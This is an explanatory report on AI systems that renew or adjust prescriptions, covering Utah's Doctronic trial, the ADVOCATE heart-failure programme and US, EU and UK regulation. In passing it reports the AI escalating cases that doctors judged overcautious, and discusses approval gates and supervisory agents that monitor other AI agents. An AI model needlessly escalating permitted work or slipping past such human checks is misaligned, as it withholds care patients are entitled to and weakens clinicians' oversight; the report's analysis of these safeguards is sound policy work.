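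Dual control requires two authorised people, so software cannot supply the second approval. It can help decide which cases go to both people, much as the supervisory agent planned in ADVOCATE, a US programme for AI in heart care, is meant to monitor other AI agents. If 5% of a hospital's 200 daily proposals were faulty, the best single judge would raise about 14 warnings a day at the accuracy Ghafouri measured, and eight or nine would be right. A second person would need about an hour and a half to review the warnings. One or two faulty proposals a day would get no warning, so only the first approver could catch them.

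## How are AI systems that renew or adjust prescriptions being tried in practice?

In the best-documented US trial, Doctronic runs an AI agent in Utah that can renew prescriptions clinicians have already written for nearly 200 common drugs, but cannot change the dose. Doctors were still approving every renewal about seven months after the launch, so the trial has tested the agent's recommendations but not how safely it works alone. ADVOCATE, a federal research programme, is meant to go further, with agents that adjust heart-failure drugs.

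### How a patient gets a renewal

A Utah state agency can suspend a rule for one company for a limited period and study what happens. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms for Doctronic. Although the title says "draft", all three parties had signed the agreement by 24 October 2025. Doctronic's service opened to patients in January 2026.

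The patient opens a free account, proves their identity through an outside verification company, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks that the name on the label matches the patient's. If it can't, the request ends and the patient gets an address for technical support. Otherwise, Doctronic looks the patient up in Surescripts, a US network that holds prescription histories. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

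The AI then carries out an eight-part assessment. It confirms what the patient takes and how, what the drug is for, and whether it is working. It asks about side effects, other medicines and supplements, and allergies. It also asks about symptoms, recent changes in health, and whether the patient has had the laboratory tests needed for the drug. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a drug or change the treatment plan, and patients can have only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician.

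A case can reach a doctor in three other ways. The software escalates it if the case is too complex, the information conflicts or the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists, who see that the renewal came from an AI, can send it back to a Doctronic doctor. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for automatic escalation but does not state them, so outsiders cannot check whether they are strict enough.

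Much of the assessment depends on what the patient reports. Suppose a woman has taken 100 µg of levothyroxine for years and recently began taking calcium tablets, which reduce how much of the drug she absorbs. The photograph and the Surescripts record show the correct prescription, but Surescripts would not list tablets she bought over the counter. If she mentions the calcium, the agent should notice the interaction and escalate. If she forgets to mention it and says her last thyroid test was fine, the renewal looks routine, and a doctor reading the same conversation would probably approve it too.

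### Three phases and the confusion over 250 cases

The agreement reduces the doctors' role in steps. In Phase 1, which originally covered the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before the renewal goes to the pharmacy. In Phase 2, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals itself and doctors review all of them afterwards. In Phase 3, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases are analysed quarterly.

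The move to Phase 2 matters more for some drugs than for others. A doctor who finds a wrong levothyroxine renewal a few days later can usually correct it before it harms the patient, but there is much less time if a patient who is already bleeding receives another month of a blood thinner.

Reports differ on whether doctors in Utah's trial would review the first 250 cases overall or the first 250 in each medication category. Fortune (2026) reported in January that they would review the first 250 renewals in each category. In March, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) said they would review the first 250 patients. The signed agreement supports the March account, but the state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the trial was originally to advance after 250 prescriptions in total.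 Now each group of medicines advances after 250 prescriptions in that group, and each move still needs the office's approval. The office gives no date for the change, so Fortune may have described a plan that was not yet in the contract.

The change makes Phase 1 considerably stricter. The drug list sorts medicines into nine classes, and if those are the groups, doctors have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before all nine can advance. Under the old rule, if patients had requested every drug on the list equally often, only six or seven of the first 250 cases would have involved the class that prevents clots. That class includes aspirin as well as apixaban and rivaroxaban, so even under the new rule, most of its 250 reviewed cases could be for aspirin. How much 250 reviewed cases can prove depends on how rare the errors are.

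Accounts of Phase 2 also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every renewal for those 1,000 patients. The state's list of contract changes does not include a reduction in that review.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but unlike the state's later agreements, it sets no pass mark.

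### What is on the drug list

The original list had 192 entries, from vitamin E and melatonin to drugs for heart failure. It leaves out warfarin, digoxin, lithium, phenytoin and tacrolimus, five of the six narrow-therapeutic-index (NTI) drugs described at the start of this report. It also omits insulin and opioids, because the trial excludes injections and controlled drugs. Even if Doctronic performs well, the trial will therefore provide little evidence about whether AI can safely renew most NTI drugs.

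Levothyroxine, the sixth, is on the list. There is a reasonable case for including it, since many people take the same dose for years, a wrong dose usually does harm slowly, and running out also does harm. But the right dose can change with pregnancy or a new medicine, and only a blood test shows whether the current dose is still right. A safe renewal would need a recent result, though the agreement only requires the AI to ask about tests.

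The list also included flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can cause dangerous rhythms, especially in people who have had a heart attack. If someone had a heart attack after the last prescription and did not mention it, renewing flecainide could be fatal. The state has since removed flecainide from the list, along with a headache tablet containing butalbital, a sedative that can cause dependence.

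The remaining drugs, apixaban and rivaroxaban, prevent clots and belong to a class on ISMP's list of high-alert medicines. The risk of stroke when a patient runs out is a good reason to make renewal easy, but a patient who keeps taking either drug after developing a bleeding ulcer may bleed to death.

The rule against changing doses prevents the most obvious AI errors, such as the 4 g vancomycin doses in the Malaysian test, but renewals still require judging the dose. For example, a man with an irregular heartbeat and a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL has just turned 80. At his last renewal, he met one criterion for a lower dose of apixaban, so 5 mg twice a day was correct. Now he meets two and should take 2.5 mg twice a day. The bottle, the pharmacy record and his answers about side effects are the same as before. The AI has to check his creatinine and detect that the unchanged prescription is now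 wrong.

Human prescribers make this mistake too, as the overridden kidney warnings at the Harvard-affiliated practices showed.

The list also includes the Parkinson's drugs pramipexole and ropinirole. An AI that refused every slightly unusual request for them could also harm patients by leaving them in sudden withdrawal while they waited for an appointment. Glimepiride and glipizide, diabetes tablets that can cause severe low blood sugar, are on the list too, but the agreement sets no special conditions for them.

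### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, had learned of the agreement only after the service was running.

They argued that renewing a drug is a clinical decision because someone has to consider whether the dose still suits the patient, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without that reassessment, they wrote, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In May, the consumer group Public Citizen supported the board in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), adding that laboratory tests may be overdue when a patient asks for a renewal.

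The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials pointed out that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They also listed the eight-part assessment, the escalation rules and the ban on changing treatment, and invited the board to review the data with them.

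The reply addresses the board's most urgent worry, since no patient was then getting a drug on the AI's authority alone. It is less convincing about the later phases, which are the purpose of the trial. Even phase 1 protects patients only to the extent that its reviewers catch the AI's errors.

The board, however, compared the AI with a careful reassessment that many patients do not get. State officials later noted that in ordinary clinics a covering clinician often goes through a queue of requests with little review of each one. An AI that asks eight sets of questions every time could collect more information than a hurried doctor does. The trial has no comparison group of patients who renewed through their usual clinic, so it can't show whether patients are better off with the AI.

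Relations have since improved. At their meeting on 18 June, board members discussed forming a working group with the AI office (Utah Medical Board, 2026). A representative of the Federation of State Medical Boards told them that its guidance covers AI as a tool to assist clinicians, but not AI that acts autonomously. One member, James Sutton, objected that they should have discussed whether to do this at all before discussing how. The working group now exists, and the state says it meets regularly with the AI office to discuss new proposals.

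The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that doctors remained wary and that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

### Does the AI need the medical record?

Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy supplied, but not why a doctor prescribed them or what happened afterwards. A full medical record may contain test results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital letters. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026 acknowledges that the information in a full record matters most in treating long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for. It gives the examples of a doctor who stops a drug at a recent visit while the old prescription still looks active in the pharmacy data, and a patient on an antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, where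 the same drug may trigger mania.

The memorandum set out three options:

- **Require the record.** Doctronic could renew a drug only after retrieving the patient's record from another provider, or after the patient agreed to a free video appointment.
- **Encourage it.** Doctronic would recommend retrieving the record or booking the free appointment on the first or second visit. Patients could refuse both and still get a renewal, but Doctronic would record why.
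- **Leave things as they were.**

The office chose the second because officials worried that a strict rule would shut out the people the trial was most likely to help. One survey estimated that 22.1% of Utah adults had no regular primary-care provider. Officials also argued that other ways of getting a refill use no more information. For instance, Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, usually for 30 days, without contacting the prescriber.

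That comparison is only partly fair because the pharmacist is covering a short gap, often for someone they know, whereas Doctronic can supply 90 days at a time and may do so more than once. Officials accepted that emergency doctors and pharmacists can see and question the patient in ways a text conversation cannot reproduce.

A bigger problem is that the list includes levothyroxine, which clinicians adjust using a blood test, spironolactone, which can raise potassium dangerously, and metformin, which may be unsafe when the kidneys fail. This undermines the officials' reasoning that the softer rule would reduce safety only slightly because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The same memorandum names kidney results for metformin and thyroid tests as benefits of having the record, and it proposes laboratory tests for several drugs on the list.

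Those proposals followed criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, and they would make the trial much safer. Officials wanted to remove flecainide and set extra conditions for the drugs below. The last column lists related drugs that the proposal leaves out.

| Drug | Proposed condition | Related drugs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Before every refill, questions about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, new painkillers and planned procedures; first supply of 30 days; a doctor's visit at about 90 days, then review every six months; current laboratory results on file | Ticagrelor |
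| Long-term prednisone | A doctor's visit at 60 days, then every three months, to check blood sugar, bone density and adrenal function | Prednisolone |
| Chlorthalidone | Blood test for salts and kidney function within 30 days of the first refill; a doctor's visit at 90 days | Hydrochlorothiazide, furosemide, torsemide |

For the blood thinners, a "yes" to any screening question would send the case to a doctor. The AI also could not renew short, tapering courses of steroids, because each course needs its own prescription. Hospitals already write similar escalation conditions into their warfarin and lithium protocols. The gaps in the last column are hard to explain. The body converts prednisone into prednisolone, so a patient on either drug faces the same risks.

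It is unclear how much of this the state has adopted. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists better record requirements and a clearer process for certain drugs among the improvements to the trial. But the state's public list of contract changes mentions only the new rule for leaving Phase 1 and the two deleted drugs.

### The first five months of results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example because the patient needed new lab work. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the doctors' verdicts on each group, which the following figures summarize.

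| What happened | Cases in every 100 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor wanted more information | 6 |
| AI escalated and the doctor agreed | 19 |
| AI escalated and the doctor thought it overcautious | 9 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. A second doctor reviewed the other 9% and thought most of them could go ahead. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

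The 91% is more informative because a second doctor saw a case only when the first had not approved it, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the approved renewals and questioned one in 20 of them, both doctors would have approved only about 86% of the AI's recommendations.

The state told the medical board that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but the second doctors overruled about two-thirds of the first doctors' requests for more information. Matching the reviewers' level of agreement is not a demanding standard when they disagree that much about the difficult cases.

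All the reviewing doctors in these results worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If a patient never mentioned a hospital stay, the doctor would not have known about it either. This kind of review is unlikely to catch errors caused by missing information, which were common in the NHS study. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could help if the evaluators compare some renewals with the patients' full records.

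Doctronic's best-known claim, reported by Fortune, is that its system matches doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time. The proposal attached to the agreement shows that this figure measures how often the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 500 urgent-care video consultations. Both founders of Doctronic were among the researchers. The study did not test renewals, so the pilot's 91% is the better guide to how the service performs.

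After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate" in any case where its doctors and the AI disagreed. An outside security test found possible weaknesses to deliberate misuse, but the office judged that existing safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. One would expect no reported incidents while doctors approve everything and the numbers are small. A patient whose dose had slowly become too high might also not connect the harm with a renewal.

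The AI erred on the side of caution, as a new system should. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of the company, told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. Approving all the needlessly escalated cases would raise approvals from 72 to 81 in every 100, but looser settings could also let through some of the 19 cases that did need a doctor. State officials said they welcomed the caution and were in no hurry to reduce it.

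Doctors in Phase 1 approve the behaviour of one version of the system. If the company then changes the settings, it is running a version that those doctors did not review. In a commentary described by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it faced at the start.

The results suggest that random checks in Phase 3 might miss most of the renewals that doctors would question. If the AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month on its own, and doctors would have wanted more information in 9% of them, 90 patients would get their drugs anyway. Checking a random 5% to 10% of renewals would find about four to nine of those cases, after the prescriptions had been renewed. Judging by the second doctors' opinions, most of the 90 renewals would probably be harmless, but the company would mainly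 learn from the checks how often the problem occurs, and few of the patients concerned would be protected.

There is little evidence yet about benefits, most of which the state planned to measure in later phases. It has heard from people who liked using the service at any hour or in another language, and some pharmacists found it convenient when a prescription needed reauthorising. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost at once to renew a second or third drug. He says that people not taking their medicines leads to 125,000 preventable US deaths a year, and he attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription. Even if both figures are right, easier renewal would prevent only some of those deaths, because some of these patients cannot afford their drugs. Comparing how many patients run out of tablets with and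 without Doctronic would provide much better evidence.

### Has the state extended the trial?

The 12-month agreement was due to end in late October 2026. Its terms allowed Doctronic to request one extension of up to 12 months, at least 30 days before the end date, but the office now says it may grant up to two extensions. As of 24 October, the office's public FAQ still described any continuation as up to the office, and did not announce a decision. If the state does not extend the agreement, Doctronic loses the protection that lets its AI authorise renewals.

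Fierce Healthcare reported that the trial was still in Phase 1 about seven months after launch. Pavelle described the arrangement at that point as "doctors in the loop, but the AI is still doing all the work". The state has not announced that any group of drugs has since moved to Phase 2, and the May figures appear to be the latest detailed results.

If a group advances, each renewal will still carry a licensed doctor's name. But the state allows that doctor to approve renewals through a protocol set for the AI, so the patient may collect the drug before the doctor has looked at the case. Liability for harm caused by such a renewal is a legal question.

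### Utah's other trials

Utah has since approved several narrower trials with more exact rules than Doctronic's. The agreement with Legion Health covers only psychiatric drugs that patients already take, such as common antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the AI may not renew antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or any controlled drug. It must pass the patient to a clinician immediately if it finds suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, a severe side effect or pregnancy.

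Legion also has pass marks for how often doctors agree with the AI. The mark is more than 98% for the first 250 requests, which a doctor reviews before the prescription goes out, and more than 99% for the next 1,000, which doctors review afterwards. Doctronic's 91% would miss both marks, as would the 97% it reached with a second doctor. The companies may count agreement differently, and Doctronic handles a much wider range of illnesses, but the gap is still a reason to want a published standard for every trial.

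The specific triggers for escalation matter as much as the numbers. Doctronic can renew many of the same antidepressants, but its agreement has no equivalent list and refers only to complexity, conflicting information and possible complications. A rule that names mania is easier to test because a reviewer can give the system 50 conversations with patients who show signs of mania and count how many it escalates.

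August AI runs a third refill trial. Nolla Health has permission to diagnose mild acne and prescribe a new treatment, which is riskier in principle than a refill. Its AI can prescribe only a few creams and gels, and it must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. This is dual control, although the state does not specify whether the second doctor can see the first one's decision. Before moving to weekly reviews of prescriptions already issued, the company must show at least 95% agreement between the AI and doctors, and no missed exclusions, across hundreds of cases.

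An acne cream therefore needs two doctors' approval, while a renewal of rivaroxaban needs one. Starting a treatment requires a diagnosis and a renewal doesn't, but if the aim is to use doctors' time where an error would do the most harm, the state should require more approvals for the rivaroxaban renewal than for the acne cream. After any severe adverse event in the newer trials, the company must also notify regulators within 24 hours and go back to having doctors review everything. That rule would be worth adding to the refill trials.

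More such trials may follow. The state's slides for the medical board mention about 40 new proposals, and Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic had talked to regulators in Arizona.

### ADVOCATE and drugs that need adjusting

Utah's refill trials leave dose changes to doctors, whereas the ADVOCATE programme would let software make some of them. ADVOCATE belongs to ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research, and aims to build AI agents to manage cardiovascular disease, according to Fierce Healthcare. Three teams are developing agents for people with heart failure, and these agents may adjust drugs on their own.

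Heart failure is a demanding test for these systems. Patients usually take several drugs, which clinicians start at low doses and raise in stages as far as blood pressure, kidney function and potassium allow. Many patients never reach the intended doses because nobody has time for the repeated small increases. An AI agent that followed them every week could fix that, but each increase can also do harm, and the drugs interact. For example, spironolactone and sacubitril-valsartan both raise potassium, and too much potassium can stop the heart.

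One of the teams, Updoc, separates the conversation with the patient from the authority to make clinical decisions. Suppose a woman on spironolactone tells the agent that she feels well and wants to move to the higher dose her doctor mentioned, but her potassium has risen from 4.6 to 5.7 mmol/L. A single language model that both talked to her and wrote the order might give too much weight to her request. If the conversational part can only pass on what she said, a separate part can check her potassium against fixed limits and block the increase. An approval gate applies the same principle when it gives an agent an account that can propose orders but not place them. The check still depends on a recent blood result and an accurate report of what she said.

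Stanford is developing a system to supervise such agents. Ghafouri's experiment with software judges suggests that this system should have direct access to the patient's data. If it read only the heart-failure agent's summary, it would probably miss a misreported potassium level. It would be much more likely to catch the error if it compared the laboratory result with the order.

The teams plan to test the agents in trials and submit them to the FDA at 24 months. Trials that compared the agents with ordinary heart-failure clinics could measure how many patients reach the right doses and how many are admitted to hospital with kidney failure or high potassium. Utah's trial cannot provide that evidence because it has no comparison group and its AI is not allowed to change doses.

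## What does the law require, and who is liable?

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, a prescription drug needs a prescription from a licensed professional, so most AI-recommended drug changes need a human approver. The law is much less specific about how carefully that person has to check the recommendation. US device rules come closest, but they depend on whether a clinician could check the software's advice, not on whether anyone does. If a bad recommendation harms a patient, the clinician who approved it, the hospital and the developer may all be liable.

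### The four tests that exempt software from US device rules

US law normally treats software intended for treating disease as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support software through the 21st Century Cures Act. To qualify, the software has to pass all four tests below. The examples come from *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance on how it interprets the tests.

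| Test | Example that passes | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from sensors and test instruments | A single potassium result | Glucose monitor readings every 30 minutes |
| 2. It works with medical information | Laboratory results, drug labels, guidelines | Genetic variants with no established relevance to the advice |
| 3. It supports or advises a health professional | A ranked list of drugs to consider | A calculator that gives a patient an insulin dose |
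| 4. The professional can review the basis for the advice and need not rely mainly on it | Treatment options shown with the guideline and the patient's matching data | Treatment options that don't show which data the software used |

Software that fails a test usually needs FDA clearance or approval before it can be sold. Software that passes can reach clinicians without FDA review. If a software function is reasonably likely to cause serious harm, the health secretary can bring it back under device law after public notice and comment.

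The first test is hard to apply to dosing software that uses several blood levels. FDA treats a series of troponin results over 24 hours, which doctors use to assess a heart attack, as a pattern, but treats daily blood chemistry results as ordinary medical information. A vancomycin program that calculates clearance from two levels taken on the same day falls between those examples, and FDA acknowledges a continuum.

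### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance isn't binding, and the four tests in the statute haven't changed. The main change concerns software that recommends a single option. In 2022 FDA took "recommendations" in the third test to mean a list of options. It now says it will not enforce device requirements for software that recommends only one option, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

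FDA still thinks a single directive fails the third test. It has only chosen not to enforce the rules, and it could reverse that choice without Congress. The law firm Cooley therefore goes slightly too far when it describes such software as "non-device" in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*. Another law firm, Covington (2026), points out that FDA doesn't define when a single option is "clinically appropriate".

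That gap matters when software recommends a dose. For the man on digoxin who starts amiodarone, published advice differs on how far to cut the digoxin, so 125 µg a day is not obviously the only appropriate dose. Software that offered two or three reasonable doses, with the reasons for each, would be in a stronger legal position. But a developer could pad the list with doses nobody would choose, which would satisfy the wording and make the screen harder to read.

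FDA also moved its concern about urgent decisions from the third test to the fourth, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin is exempt if it passes the fourth test, but software that assesses the risk of digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote is a device.

Cooley gives a response within 24 hours as an example of urgency that makes software a device. However, at a town hall in March, reported in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that predicting harm within 24 hours does not necessarily make software a device. Software that proposes a digoxin reduction on Friday afternoon, with the next dose due on Saturday morning, might therefore not count as a device on grounds of urgency if the cardiologist has time to look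 at the results.

FDA is concerned about automation bias, which it says increases when someone has to act urgently. Cooley objects that FDA's only citation is a 2004 aerospace article. The objection is fair, but better evidence for the bias now exists, including the experiment with medical students and faulty alerts. The evidence that time pressure makes the bias worse is more mixed.

### Three products under the four tests

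A digoxin adviser whose advice a clinician can check would probably be exempt. In this example, the software reads the latest creatinine and potassium results, weight and drug list, shows the formula from the drug's label, offers two doses with the reasons for each, and reports missing data. FDA recommends that such software also come with a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated it. The agency said at the town hall that software using a language model may also pass if it gives the professional enough information to review the basis for its advice.

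A model that estimates a vancomycin dose from hundreds of variables and displays only the number would be a device, even if it were very accurate and a pharmacist approved every dose. FDA's closest example is software that recommends follow-up after mammograms. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and clinicians had time to consider its advice. FDA still counts it as a device because clinicians could not see which information it used, enough detail about the validation data, or which variables most influenced the result. A dose adviser that showed clinicians this information could be exempt even if it were often wrong.

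The fourth test also depends on what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do, which may differ from what clinicians actually do. In the London sepsis simulation, doctors did not look more at the AI's explanations when its advice was dangerous. FDA says developers may sometimes need usability tests to show that their software allows independent review, but at the town hall it had no specific recommendations on what would count as good evidence.

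The third test covers software that advises health care professionals and is "not intended to replace or direct" their judgement. An agent that sends an order without a clinician replaces that judgement, so the exemption does not cover it. The answer is less certain with an approval gate. If the agent drafts an order and a clinician decides on it, the agent's advice may be exempt, and sending the order is close to clerical work. However, FDA takes the level of automation into account, and Covington notes that the guidance doesn't address AI-generated prescription renewals. A developer who removed the gate in a later update could turn exempt software into a device that FDA has never authorised.

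FDA showed what it will accept when it cleared UpDoc, which helps manage medicines for adults with type 2 diabetes, according to the agency's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. UpDoc's developer is also building one of the ADVOCATE agents. As in the company's heart-failure agent, the language model only handles the conversation. Insulin doses change only within limits that clinicians set, according to Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026). The doctor therefore approves a treatment plan in advance.

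The clearance letter, FDA (2025), puts UpDoc in Class II, the middle of three risk classes, under a regulation for lung-function calculators. FDA also uses this regulation for drug-dose calculators. UpDoc is a cleared product that contains a language model. Penn LDI, Penn's health-policy institute, has written that FDA had yet to authorise any generative AI model, which is true of a model on its own.

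### FDA's ideas for generative AI

In August 2026, FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper proposes ranking each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the most independent category includes prescribing a drug.

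Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that FDA, for example, ranks advice on adjusting long-acting insulin high even though it is only information. FDA ranks automatically prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat below automatically starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. FDA also suggests testing whether agents stop for a human check before taking irreversible actions, which is the purpose of an approval gate.

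FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps developers through FDA review, supports this because a study before launch tests only one version of a product. Pre-launch studies do have that weakness, but monitoring finds errors after patients have been exposed to them. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and clinicians review a random 5%, the company would have to issue about 20,000 renewals to expect one dangerous case in the sample. By then, about 20 patients would have received a dangerous prescription.

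None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt FDA's authority over devices that do a doctor's work. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. The comment period closed on 19 October, and Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that FDA received hundreds of comments.

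### Who may prescribe in the United States

Federal law allows a pharmacy to dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it. The states decide who qualifies. Doctors do in every state, but the prescribing powers of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists vary.

Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that Utah granted Doctronic temporary exceptions to the state's rules on licensing, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing. The state did not make the company's AI a licensed prescriber. The signed agreement, published by the Utah Department of Commerce (2026), does not waive any cybersecurity law, and Doctronic must still tell patients that they are dealing with generative AI before it discusses their request.

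Utah cannot waive federal device law. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had sought FDA permission. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told IT Brief UK that the system could fall under state authority because it acts as a practitioner, but that the FDA can treat AI as a device when it diagnoses or treats disease.

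FDA's guidance points towards the second view, because the exemption does not cover software that advises patients or replaces a professional's judgement. The agency signalled that it did not plan to intervene, but that enforcement decision doesn't settle whether the AI is a device. FDA could change its mind, especially if the AI began sending renewals without prior review.

H.R. 238, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025, would go much further than Utah has. It would let AI count as a practitioner if a state statute authorised the AI to prescribe the drug and FDA had cleared, approved or authorised the technology. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

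States have mostly allowed experiments so far, although a July 2026 *PYMNTS* headline described them as moving to "license AI doctors". According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, Arizona and Texas have AI sandboxes, which relax rules for approved trials, and Wyoming was preparing one. A sandbox does not give AI a general right to prescribe. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 1188, lets practitioners use AI for treatment recommendations but requires them to review the records the AI creates.

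### European Union

EU law has no equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a clinician can check. In a 2017 ruling on prescribing software sold by Philips, the EU's Court of Justice held that a software function is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses. The digoxin adviser would therefore be a device in the EU, even though it would probably not need FDA review.

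The Medical Device Regulation then classifies the software by the harm its advice could cause. Under Rule 11, software that informs treatment decisions is normally Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Read literally, the rule puts software that advises on warfarin doses in Class III, because a wrong dose can kill. Under guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, the class also depends on how strongly the software steers the decision, so software whose advice a clinician weighs with other information can fall into a lower class. From Class IIa upwards, an independent body must assess the device before sale.

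That assessment also makes an AI dosing device "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse who can see a warning but lacks the authority to stop an order would not meet this requirement.

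Neither article requires a person to approve every recommendation. The Act requires a form of dual control only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera against a watchlist, so the requirement does not cover high-risk drug changes. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a biometric match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, EU hospitals have to rely on device rules, data protection law and national prescribing rules.

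### United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Under its guidance, decision-support software is likely to be a medical device if it applies automated reasoning to a patient's data, for example to calculate a dose. Great Britain's regulations date from 2002 and follow an older EU directive, under which developers could place much of this software in the lowest class and certify it themselves. The MHRA has said it intends to put more software in higher classes. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare, including how developers, healthcare organisations and professionals should share responsibility.

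MHRA rules govern whether a supplier can sell the software. The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 limit prescribing to doctors, dentists and suitably qualified nurses, pharmacists and other professionals. AI can therefore recommend or draft a drug change, but one of these professionals has to prescribe it.

The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, holds them responsible for every prescription they sign, including repeat prescriptions that a colleague started. A GP who approves a batch of AI-prepared renewals is therefore responsible for each one. NHS England treats AI as support for professionals, who make the final decision about care. It also requires suppliers and NHS organisations to assess clinical risks before using such software.

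### Who pays when a drug change harms a patient?

A patient who sues a clinician for negligence generally has to show that the care fell below a reasonable professional standard and that this caused the harm. Neither following an AI's advice nor overriding it is a defence in itself. If a doctor approves phenytoin 450 mg without looking at the latest blood level, the court will ask whether a reasonable doctor would have done so.

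A hospital can be liable for its employees' mistakes and for its own, such as buying unsuitable software or assigning too few reviewers. In England, the NHS normally pays compensation for negligence by its staff, so an approving doctor is unlikely to pay personally. The General Medical Council could still investigate the doctor.

Developers can face claims that they designed the product badly or failed to warn about a known weakness. US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product in such claims. Many states apply the "learned intermediary" rule, under which the maker of a prescription drug or device generally meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. A developer of dosing software could argue that it met the same duty by warning the approving clinician.

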